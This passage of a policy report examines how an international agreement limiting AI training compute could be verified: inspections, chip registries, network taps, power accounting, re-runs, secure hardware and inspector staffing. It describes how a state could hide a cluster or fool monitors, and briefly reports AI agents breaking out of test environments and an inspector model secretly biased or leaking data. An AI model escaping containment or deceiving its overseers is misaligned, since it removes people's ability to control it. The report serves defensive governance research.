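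The weakness of this arrangement is that the technical body sees only what governments choose to share. To persuade others that a site is suspicious, a government may have to reveal how good its satellites are or that it has an informant inside, so it will sometimes stay silent. Members that gather little intelligence themselves have to take the large states' claims on trust.

A challenge inspection is meant to settle such a claim. The Executive Council has to approve it by consensus, the suspected country must give access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The annual limit protects members from inspections used for harassment or industrial espionage. But the consensus rule lets the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious but would prove nothing, because governments also keep foreigners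 out of military sites that have no AI chips.

Whether 24 hours is short enough depends on the size of the site. An operator could stop a training run and erase the evidence in minutes, but removing the chips from a large site would be harder. To remove 10,000 chips, the operator would have to take out about 1,250 eight-chip servers in a day, probably under satellite observation, and the cooling plant would remain. An operator with 100 chips in a container could move it by lorry before the inspectors arrived.

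Twenty visits a year are enough only if intelligence has narrowed the search. If a country has 100 equally suspicious sites and one contains a violation, a year's 20 inspections have a 20% chance of finding it. That is roughly the minimum needed to deter cheating if the penalty is four times the gain. If the list has 1,000 sites, the chance falls to 2%. The United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, and visiting those alone would use up almost seven years of the country's inspection quota.

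### The registration schedule

Scher and colleagues set out when authorities should have found existing clusters and started monitoring them.

| Deadline | Clusters to register (H100-equivalents) | Time the smallest of them needs to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

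The deadlines closely match the last column, so authorities are supposed to reach each cluster at about the time it could complete a forbidden training run. This is the speed required, and authorities may not be able to achieve it. The deadlines don't match for the largest sites, which cross the threshold within hours, so monitors would have to be in place there before the agreement took effect.

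Scher and colleagues assume that national authorities would already be watching clusters of more than 1,000 chips, and that companies might have installed monitoring equipment voluntarily. On day 1, domestic and foreign staff would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. With that preparation, the first deadline is plausible for sites that owners declare. There are probably not many more than a thousand of these sites, and most could keep operating where they are. They would also hold most of the chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about a different proposal for a US–China deal, put the share of AI-relevant computing capacity in large data centres that owners could declare at about 99%.

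The day 10 deadline is much tighter. By the estimates Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres draw more than one megawatt, roughly what 1,000 H100s need. Many of them contain only ordinary servers, and nobody could visit them all in ten days. Authorities could meet the deadline only if they already had complete sales records that showed where the chips are as well as who bought them. By day 100, authorities would also be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying the larger transfers.

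The final deadline is hard to reconcile with the draft's own rules, which give parties 120 days to submit a full register. Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to continue for most of two years, so some owners would be in breach long before anyone found them. This delay is tolerable if each cluster is used alone, but less so if a violator links many of them over the internet, a danger that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* examines.

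The schedule looks achievable for most of the world's chips if governments want it to succeed and spend about a year preparing, but it puts no pressure on a government that has decided to keep a site secret.

### How much a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Their rough upper bound for a single hidden cluster is about a million chips, the number that nobody can account for. They give no probability of detection because it depends so much on what intelligence agencies can do.

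A second estimate comes from the supplement on covert projects to AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The supplement, as quoted by a reader discussing the plan, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% interval and assumes that both sides carry out their plans competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the project.

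That median is for a world with far more chips than today's. The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000, which overlaps with Koopmanschap and Barten's range. Both estimates are educated guesses. The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

The danger from a hidden project of this size depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. In *Plan A*, declared projects continue under supervision, and Rodriguez and Cox report the claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with them. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that once AI systems are speeding up AI research, a tenfold cut in computing capacity makes progress about six times slower. Under a halt like MIRI's, declared projects stop, so a hidden cluster could overtake them even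 if it progressed slowly. A strict ban therefore needs better detection than a managed slowdown.

### A hidden site of 10,000 chips

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s in an unused hall at an aluminium smelter. The chips would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices. At 700 watts each, they alone would draw 7 megawatts. The whole data centre would need about 10 megawatts based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, while scaling down Teague and colleagues' estimate for 100,000 chips gives 15 megawatts.

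A satellite search would probably find this site on open ground from its cooling equipment, but the smelter hides it much better. Large smelters draw hundreds of megawatts, so another 10 or 15 could pass as a change in production. The power lines are already there, and the hall would sit among other hot buildings. Automated analysis of images and electricity records, the cheapest part of the search, would therefore probably miss it.

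If the government had bought the chips openly, sales records would help, because investigators could compare them with its declarations and find that 10,000 chips were missing. If the chips had been smuggled or made domestically, investigators would be looking for 0.05% of the world's stock, which is a hundredth of the size of the error that Epoch corrected in April.

The staff are a greater risk to the project. At the fault rate Meta experienced, a training run on 10,000 chips would be interrupted about five times a day, so technicians would have to be on site permanently. Any of them might reveal the project, as might the people who installed the equipment. An inspector who entered the hall would recognise a data centre immediately, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. The quota would allow this in a country with a dozen smelters, but not in one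 with hundreds of factories that could also hide a data centre.

The site would break the 10^24 FLOP ban in just over a day, almost certainly before anyone noticed. Reaching 10^27 FLOP, the illustrative danger level used earlier, would take 3.2 years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the government could get an equivalent result in about two years, including a wait of just over a year before starting the run. Investigators would have roughly two years or more to find an informant, trace a shipment or get an inspector inside.

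## Checking how declared chips are used

A register shows where a data centre's chips are, but the same chips can run an approved model one day and train a forbidden one the next. Inspectors have to find out which is happening without learning what the owner has good reason to hide. A company's training code and data are among its most valuable secrets, a visitor could steal the file containing its trained model, and some of the work may be for an army or an intelligence agency.

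How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm writing about its own field, gives three examples of claims that an operator might have to prove: that certain chips run models but never train them, that a model has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is using agreed code and data. A halt like the one in the MIRI draft mostly needs proof that nobody is training. Rules that permit supervised training also need checks on models, code and data, which bring inspectors much closer to the secrets.

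### Network traffic between chips

A large training run divides the work among thousands of chips, which repeatedly exchange updates to the model. Chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Inspectors would check the cabling and make sure nobody changed it, without needing to see any code.

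Suppose a group of chips produces 100,000 word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, and inspectors cap its outside connection at ten times that rate, or 4 megabytes a second. To help train a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), the group might have to send updates of about 200 gigabytes each. Sending one update would take about 14 hours, whereas ordinary training needs one every few seconds.

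Developers are learning to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, which will erode this margin. A group of chips can also train a model by itself. At the speeds used earlier, 128 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about three months, but would need 250 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Bandwidth caps therefore work much better for enforcing a ban on very large runs than for enforcing a low threshold. They cannot stop a group from generating text that another cluster uses as training material. Scher and Thiergart think the caps would need only minor changes to existing technology, but the caps are still only a proposal.

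Inspectors could also record the traffic between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, describes network taps, devices that copy this traffic. Both sides would vet the taps, and a secure computer would compare the recorded data with what the declared job should have produced. Engineers could add some versions of the taps to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. Taps miss whatever happens inside a single chip, and researchers have not yet shown that traffic records are enough to establish that a cluster ran only the declared job.

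### Power and heat

A power meter shows how hard chips are working, and so does their heat, because nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. Inspectors might recognise training from the pattern of power use, since thousands of chips in a training run tend to speed up and pause together, while the load on a public service follows its users' demand. Scher and Thiergart think recognising training this way is probably too difficult against a government determined to cheat. An operator could, for example, run dummy calculations to disguise the pattern. Inspectors have a better chance if they can see the code temporarily, because they can then collect correctly labelled readings to compare with later ones.

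Power readings may be more useful for checking the operator's declarations. The operator declares every job, and inspectors calculate how much computation those jobs required. They then compare that figure with the amount of computation indicated by the power readings, and any large gap suggests undeclared work.

The less accurate the estimate, the more work an operator could hide. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, sets a target error of at most 10% against benchmarks that relate an H100's power use to its computation. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, a consistent error of 10% could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in 12 days. An operator could also claim that its declared jobs run less efficiently than they do and use the spare time for secret work. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast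 each job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem, along with finding or building suitable sensors.

### Re-running declared work

The sampling scheme in Shavit's paper relies on developers to show which job produced each fingerprint that a chip saved. Inspectors can test such a claim by repeating part of the job:

1. The developer records the job's code, data and settings, along with regular snapshots of the model. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so that it cannot change the records later without being caught.
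2. Inspectors choose a stretch of the job at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the snapshot from the start of that stretch, repeats the calculations and compares the result with the next snapshot.

A match is strong evidence that the developer described that stretch truthfully, and no inspector has to see the code or the model. Inspectors can check a model in public use the same way, by repeating a sample of users' requests.

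The computing itself is affordable. To re-run 1% of the work of a 10,000-chip data centre, inspectors would need about 100 similar chips, which cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices. Providing a place for them that both sides trust is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a mutually verified data centre, possibly on neutral ground. Each government would have to be sure that the machines neither leaked its secrets nor gave false results in the other's favour, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

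Two honest runs of the same job may also differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches, which makes cheating easier. A developer could claim that a job ran twice when it ran once, and use the spare time for something else. It could also write code that appears harmless when inspectors rerun it. Baker and colleagues outline ways to handle inexact results and repeated operations, but they still want tests that can detect deceptive code and data. Even a perfect match can't rule out jobs that the developer left off the list, so inspectors also need the power accounts.

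### Signed statements from the chip

Confidential computing lets a chip report what it ran. The chip has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps a program and its data out of the machine owner's reach. When a program loads, the chip calculates the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. Inspectors compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If the two match and the signature is valid, they conclude, without seeing the data, that a genuine chip loaded that program.

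Nvidia already sells chips with this feature. Lucid is developing software for the sealed area that reports only yes or no on whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, which cites no sources.

The feature is common because it helps customers protect their data from other people with access to the machine. Under an international agreement, the likely attacker would be a government with the chip in its own building and plenty of time to take it apart. If its engineers extracted the secret key, they could sign false statements. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A statement about one chip also can't be used to detect an unregistered chip in the next room.

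The chip's supplier could also build in a hidden weakness for its own government to use. Free Times reports that China is sceptical of Western verification technology, and connects this with a 2025 dispute over American lawmakers' suggestions for tracking Nvidia's chips and disabling them remotely. One remedy would be to publish a chip's design and scan finished chips to confirm that they match it, but Baker and colleagues list this as research still to be done.

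A separate secure processor beside each chip could avoid some of these difficulties. It would compare the chip's memory with the declared job, and a protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because engineers could add one version to chips already in use. The processor could also help enforce an agreement by restricting what the chip does.

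### Six layers of evidence

Each technique has gaps, so Baker and colleagues combine the techniques with evidence from people. They argue that each of the scheme's six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Closest view of what a chip ran | Untrusted suppliers; older chips may need replacing |
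| Network taps | Some can be added to existing chips | Analysis of the traffic is unsolved |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers and sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
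| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

Using several layers helps because a violator has to evade all of them. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But Baker and colleagues describe the layers as only "largely independent", and some could fail together. The layers based on taps and on sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so one flaw in those computers could undermine both. A government that can stop its engineers from reporting a violation probably also has a better chance of getting them through interviews without revealing it.

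Their scheme covers thousands of chips working for several months, which is far more computing than a forbidden run under the MIRI draft requires.

Harack and colleagues make harsher assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over small data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that rules may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing with the means available in 2025, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The two main parts of their scheme are special verification hardware in data centres and the mutually verified data centre. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

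### An AI system as inspector

A matching fingerprint or a successful re-run shows which code a developer used, but someone still has to judge whether the code breaks a rule, such as the MIRI draft's restrictions on research into more efficient training. A human inspector who read the code would leave knowing its secrets. Scher and Thiergart mention that an AI system trusted by both sides could do this work instead.

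The two governments would agree on an AI system and its instructions and install both in a sealed data centre. The inspected country would supply its code, data or model. The AI system would examine this material and output only a verdict, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". The operators would then wipe the machines. A single yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a long series of well-chosen questions could reveal a great deal.

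Both governments would have to trust several things:

- The material is genuine. A country could submit harmless code and run something else, so re-runs or signed statements have to tie the submission to the chips.
- The inspecting model has no hidden bias. Whoever trained it might have taught it to overlook one country's violations, or to pass on secrets through the pattern of its verdicts.
- The inspected country cannot fool the model. It writes the material that the model reads, and if it has a copy of the model, it can practise until a deception works.
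- The sealed data centre also contains the AI system itself. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in 2026, so neither government could take this for granted.

A verdict of "not compliant" would raise another problem, because other governments would want evidence before imposing a penalty. The accused country would then have to reveal some of the information the system was meant to protect or ask everyone to accept an automated verdict without evidence. The verdict may be more useful as grounds for a closer inspection. Scher and Thiergart say the whole idea depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

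They also discuss training AI systems to refuse work that would violate an agreement, which would matter more as AI does more of the research. They think this could probably be done for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

### Whether better verification exposes more secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle the matter by visiting the site, but they could also use the visit to spy. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

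Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI presents the same difficulty and that better technology can make it worse. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors may ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The answers also indicate how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Improving software's ability to find violations in this data also improves its ability to find secrets. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images and hiring records. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

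The inspected country therefore releases less data. The other side, now less certain, asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. Daley gives a nuclear precedent, in which a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that made it easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out.

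Harack (2026) argues more optimistically in *AI Verification*, published four months before Daley's essay, that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. The technical argument is that sealed computers can examine far more data than they disclose. Daley accepts part of this argument. A zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else) can limit what its own record discloses under stated assumptions, but it cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources or settle how much doubt a government should tolerate.

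Daley would require designers to separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards success against a hostile state as unproven. Sealed computation can let inspectors gather evidence while exposing fewer secrets, but governments would then argue about whether the computation is secure.

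A strict ban on large training runs may need less intrusive checks on declared chips than a managed slowdown does. Daley's example is a deal under which large training runs continue and each side declares them and accepts monitoring, so inspectors have to look closely at a laboratory's most secret work. Under a ban, declared data centres would only run existing models, and inspectors could learn much of what they need from the cabling.

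### How close the technology is to use

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They thought inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. They also thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the secure processor beside each chip in less than two years. Harack and colleagues expected that checks on data-centre computing could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues thought whistleblower and interview programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until research had advanced substantially.

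The cost is harder to estimate than the time. Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to need major investment in developing and installing the equipment. Inspectors would need about 200,000 chips to re-run 1% of the work done by the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Those chips would cost roughly $6 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Random sampling might let inspectors re-run a much smaller share, but the $6 billion excludes taps, sensors and secure buildings. Replacing all existing chips with more secure ones would cost about $600 billion at the same price, though owners replace their chips every few years anyway.

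Amodo is now building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running computations, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack typically holds a few dozen chips, while a large data centre has 100,000 or more. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory.

Lucid Computing builds and repairs equipment that a government-funded institute tries to defeat. The institute chooses its attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and both have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. The attacks include forged chip statements, false power readings and hidden network routes. Lucid also wants the system to detect when chips have been moved or traffic exceeds an approved limit. It has yet to show that its equipment can meet these targets. The arrangement is still a good one, because a firm testing its own product would have a reason to go easy on it.

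A test in Europe may not persuade the Chinese government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, emphasises research that both countries can trust. It draws lessons from past cooperation, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that inspectors can check, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The labels suggest that inspections and interviews count as oversight, re-runs and signed statements as proof, and controls on cabling as infrastructure. Some methods are more mature than others, and the paper calls for more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

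Joint testing has a nuclear precedent. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted, and Daley warns that AI governance cannot wait that long. He suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also call for the United States to speed up verification research, even though they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the harms.

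Governments could start checking declared chips before the technology is ready if they accepted more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access, such as inspectors inside data centres, can often substitute for missing technology, though Daley expects governments to resist this kind of access. Governments could also turn the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI tools, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm they stayed closed. Better verification would let the data centres reopen. If that is right, a treaty signed before the technology is ready would immediately disrupt services for everyone who uses existing AI, which would make governments less willing to sign.

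## How many inspectors are needed, and what remote monitoring saves

Enough inspectors inside data centres can partly replace missing technology. Nobody has yet had to monitor hundreds of data centres at once, so we have to estimate the number of inspectors from staffing in other fields and assumptions about the work.

### Existing inspectorates

The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The table compares its 2023 safeguards work with rounded recent figures for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the organisation that runs the nuclear test-ban monitoring network.

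| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | What it covers | Visits a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA safeguards | 848 | €190 million | 1,367 nuclear sites | 3,136 |
| OPCW | About 500 | About €80 million | About 5,000 industrial plants, plus weapons sites | About 240 to industry |
| Test-ban network | About 300 | About $130 million | The whole planet, from 337 planned stations and laboratories | None |

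The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors, according to one of its brochures, so each inspector has roughly two colleagues who analyse samples, maintain equipment or manage the work. If those inspectors did all 14,302 days of fieldwork in 2023, they averaged about 52 days each at nuclear sites. Travel, preparation and reports fill much of the rest of the year. The workload grew slightly in 2024, when the IAEA carried out over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 sites.

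The IAEA decides how often to inspect by estimating how long each possible route to a bomb would take in each state. Routes that need two years or less get the most frequent and intensive checks, and those that need five years or more get the fewest. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency had applied a stricter version of this method to 45 states by mid-2025. In almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. An AI inspectorate could similarly rank data centres by how long a prohibited AI project would take at each one, which would concentrate its staff at the largest.

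Each year the OPCW visits about one in twenty of the industrial plants it covers, although it visits those handling the most dangerous chemicals more often. A data centre can switch to a forbidden job within minutes, so visits this rare would deter very little without automated monitoring between them.

The test-ban organisation monitors for explosions with seismic, underwater and infrasound stations, and samples the air for radioactive particles. It does not send inspectors to suspected test sites because it will have the right to do so only once the treaty enters into force, which has not yet happened.

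The nearest thing to an AI inspectorate is the European Commission's AI Office, which reported more than 125 staff in 2025. Only some of them enforce the rules on general-purpose models, since the office also promotes research and AI adoption. It can manage with few people because it deals with few companies, mostly through documents and tests of their models, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Guarding data centres would take more people. If two inspectors had to be present at each site at all times, 125 could cover about a dozen sites.

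### What automation changed at the IAEA

The IAEA has used cameras and seals for decades and increasingly receives their data in Vienna or its regional offices. If remote monitoring saved a lot of fieldwork, days in the field should have fallen as it spread. The table's figures for 2021, 2022 and 2023 come from the IAEA. The earliest column comes from the American Nuclear Society, whose count of verifications matches the 2018 count in World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

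| | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites monitored remotely | 137 | 148 | 159 | 165 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,378 | 1,414 | 1,376 |
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 3,042 | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,649 | 14,066 | 14,302 |
| Days per verification | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Between 2018 and 2023, the number of remotely monitored sites rose by 20%, and days in the field rose by 5%. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 11%, faster than the fieldwork. Remote monitoring may therefore have helped the agency handle more work without reducing its total days in the field. These totals can't confirm that, because nobody knows how many days inspectors would have needed without the equipment, and the pandemic disrupted travel in the middle of the period.

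Particular tasks show the savings more clearly. With remote transmission, inspectors no longer have to collect data at each site, and failing equipment is found early. Inspectors can check a new type of seal on site, while they had to send many older seals to headquarters. A partly autonomous robot now examines spent fuel in storage ponds, which shortens visits and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation. At five facilities, a laser curtain detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal every container.

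Machine learning has mainly reduced the time inspectors spend reviewing camera footage. By mid-2025, the IAEA had authorised image-review software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports a "substantial reduction" in review time but gives no number. Reviewing footage is only part of an inspector's job, and someone still has to install the cameras and investigate what they show.

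The IAEA does not plan to let AI decide whether a state is complying. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, its summary of a January 2025 workshop, concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors or analysts, or recommend conclusions about a state, and that people still have to validate its output. Some of the technical reasons are now out of date because AI models have improved greatly since the workshop. But however much the models improve, a government accused of cheating will still want to know who reached that conclusion and why.

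Automation also moves costs from salaries to equipment. In June 2025, the IAEA's safeguards register listed about 55,600 items that had cost over €259 million, about 1.6 times the safeguards department's regular budget for 2023. From the late 2020s, the IAEA expects replacement costs to exceed past contributions. According to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new tools depends heavily on voluntary support from member states. An AI inspectorate funded this way would need the United States and China to keep paying to develop the tools used to inspect them.

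Remote monitoring has been most valuable where inspectors could not travel safely. In Ukraine, cameras, seals and unattended sensors helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material at sites its inspectors had difficulty reaching. But remote monitoring cannot fully replace access. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lacked access for almost a year to the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025, and so could no longer account for the nuclear material previously declared there. Remote equipment needs power, a connection and a host that does not interfere with it. When it stops transmitting, inspectors have to visit the site to find out what happened.

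### An estimate for AI data centres

The following estimate covers only the monitoring of declared data centres. It leaves out the search for hidden ones and the work of national authorities. The inputs are:

- There are 1,000 sites, which is within the range given earlier for data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts.
- Inspectors work in pairs. American nuclear plants usually have at least two resident inspectors, and the MIRI draft wants both American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve training runs.
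- One person works 1,700 hours a year after holidays and training. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one post occupied day and night takes about five people, and a pair of posts takes ten.
- Every inspector needs two other staff, as at the IAEA.
- Each employee costs €224,000 a year, which is the IAEA's 2023 safeguards budget, including voluntary funds, divided by its staff.

Two resident inspectors per site, working normal hours, would come to 2,000 inspectors. A pair on duty at all times would require 10,000.

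Suppose that, with remote monitoring, two inspectors visit each of 1,000 sites four times a year for three days each time. That makes 24,000 inspector-days in the field, which takes about 460 inspectors at the IAEA's rate of 52 field days each per year. A monitoring centre with one desk for every 50 sites, staffed around the clock, adds about 100 people. If each site has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, and each alarm takes two inspectors two days to resolve, false alarms add about 30 more. The total is roughly 600 people.

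| Arrangement for 1,000 sites | Inspectors | All staff | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two residents, normal hours | 2,000 | 6,000 | €1.3 billion |
| A pair always on duty | 10,000 | 30,000 | €6.7 billion |
| Remote monitoring and quarterly visits | 600 | 1,800 | €0.4 billion |
| A pair always on duty at the 100 largest sites, remote monitoring elsewhere | 1,500 | 4,500 | €1 billion |

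Remote monitoring cuts the number of inspectors by 94% compared with constant presence, but by only 70% compared with two resident inspectors per site. The saving also depends on how often inspectors still visit. With monthly visits, remote monitoring would need about 1,500 inspectors, not far below the 2,000 needed with residents. The costs exclude most of the equipment needed to make remote monitoring trustworthy.

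The mixed arrangement looks the most sensible. The largest data centres can complete a forbidden run within hours, so if the monitoring link failed at one, inspectors travelling from another country would arrive too late to see what it was doing, while people already in the building could look immediately. A site with 10,000 chips would still be years from the illustrative danger level, so a visit within a few days is usually enough.

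Reducing the number of sites could save as much labour as monitoring them remotely. If governments gathered the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips into sites of 100,000 each, there would be about 200 sites, and keeping two inspectors on duty at each at all times would take 2,000 people instead of 10,000. However, sites that large might need more than two inspectors at a time, and moving the chips would be expensive. If the regime instead had to monitor 10,000 smaller sites, it would need 100,000 inspectors for constant presence or about 6,000 with remote monitoring.

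This estimate is much higher than Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors because those inspectors would only sample chips, not watch buildings.

Even the most expensive arrangement would cost less than the chips for three data centres of 100,000 H100s, at 2025 prices. Finding and training inspectors would be harder than paying for them. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course. Eleven completed it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven began in March 2025. At two classes of eleven a year, training 600 inspectors would take 27 years. The course also lasts longer than the 120 days the MIRI draft allows for declaring chips. A regime would have to recruit engineers who already know data centres and begin training them well before the agreement took effect.

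### The work that alarms create

When a data centre's power reading does not match its declared jobs, someone still has to find out why. As more of the monitoring is automated, people spend more of their time explaining flagged discrepancies.

The test-ban network has worked this way for years. Its stations send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, where software picks out signals, groups those that seem to come from the same event, and estimates where and when it happened. The software produces a first list of events within hours and refines it as more data arrives. Human analysts then correct the list, discard events that the software put together from unrelated signals, and add some that it missed. Their bulletin goes to member states, which decide for themselves whether an explosion was a nuclear test. Automation lets a staff of a few hundred monitor the planet, but analysts are still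 needed to check the results.

An AI regime could face many more alarms than the estimate above assumes. If it checks 10,000 sites every day and 0.1% of the checks give a false alarm, it will have

10,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 3,650 false alarms a year

or ten a day. If each one takes two inspectors two days on site, the total is 14,600 inspector-days, slightly more than all the fieldwork the IAEA did in 2023.

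Because violations are rare, almost every alarm would be false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site per day. Suppose ten of the 10,000 sites cheat in a given year and the system catches nine of them. Inspectors would receive 3,659 alarms that year, of which 99.8% would be false.

Banks have the same problem when they automatically compare customers and payments with sanctions lists. Industry estimates vary but commonly put the share of false alerts above 90%, often because an innocent customer has a name similar to a listed one. This is the share of alerts that are false, whereas the 0.1% above is the share of innocent checks that trigger an alarm. The AI regime would have nine real alerts a year, so getting its share of false alerts down to even 95% would mean having no more than 171 false alarms. That would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.005%, roughly a twentieth of the rate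 assumed.

Banks cope because a clerk can clear many alerts in minutes by comparing a date of birth or an address. Inspectors need similarly quick ways to dismiss false alarms. Operators could announce maintenance in advance and agree to show a room on camera when asked. If staff could clear 90% of the 3,650 alarms from a desk in two hours each, the work would take about four full-time people. The remaining 365 visits would need about 28 inspectors, compared with about 280 if every alarm led to a visit. Visits to declared sites would also have to not count towards the yearly quota of 20 challenge inspections, because false alarms in a country with many data centres would otherwise use it up.

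Requiring two sensors to go off before raising an alarm is another way to reduce false alarms. Suppose each of the 10,000 sites has five independent sensors, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day. If any one sensor can raise the alarm, there are about 18,000 false alarms a year, but if two have to go off on the same day, there are only about 36. However, this also makes missing a violation more likely. If each sensor has a 50% chance of detecting it, at least one does so 97% of the time, but two or more do so only 81% of the time. In practice, sensors are not fully independent, because a power cut or an operator can set off several at once.

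An operator that wants to cheat has a reason to cause false alarms. It could interrupt the power or block a camera every few days, each time with a plausible excuse, until inspectors stopped taking its alarms seriously. The regime would therefore have to count each site's alarms and treat an unusual number as grounds for a visit, even if each had an innocent explanation.

AI systems could also clear some of the alarms. Software that correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms would leave people with about 37 a year, but it might also dismiss a real one, and nobody would look at that site again. Inspectors could guard against this by checking a random sample of dismissed alarms. A 5% sample would add about 180 cases a year. It would probably show whether the software often made mistakes, but it would most likely miss a single violation that the software had wrongly cleared.

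## Chips that enforce limits themselves

Inspectors who confirm a forbidden training run can report it, but they cannot stop it if the host government refuses to cooperate. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature, built into a chip or attached to it, that reports, limits or blocks the chip's use. If it worked, it could stop the run without anyone entering the building.

### Checking location by signal delay

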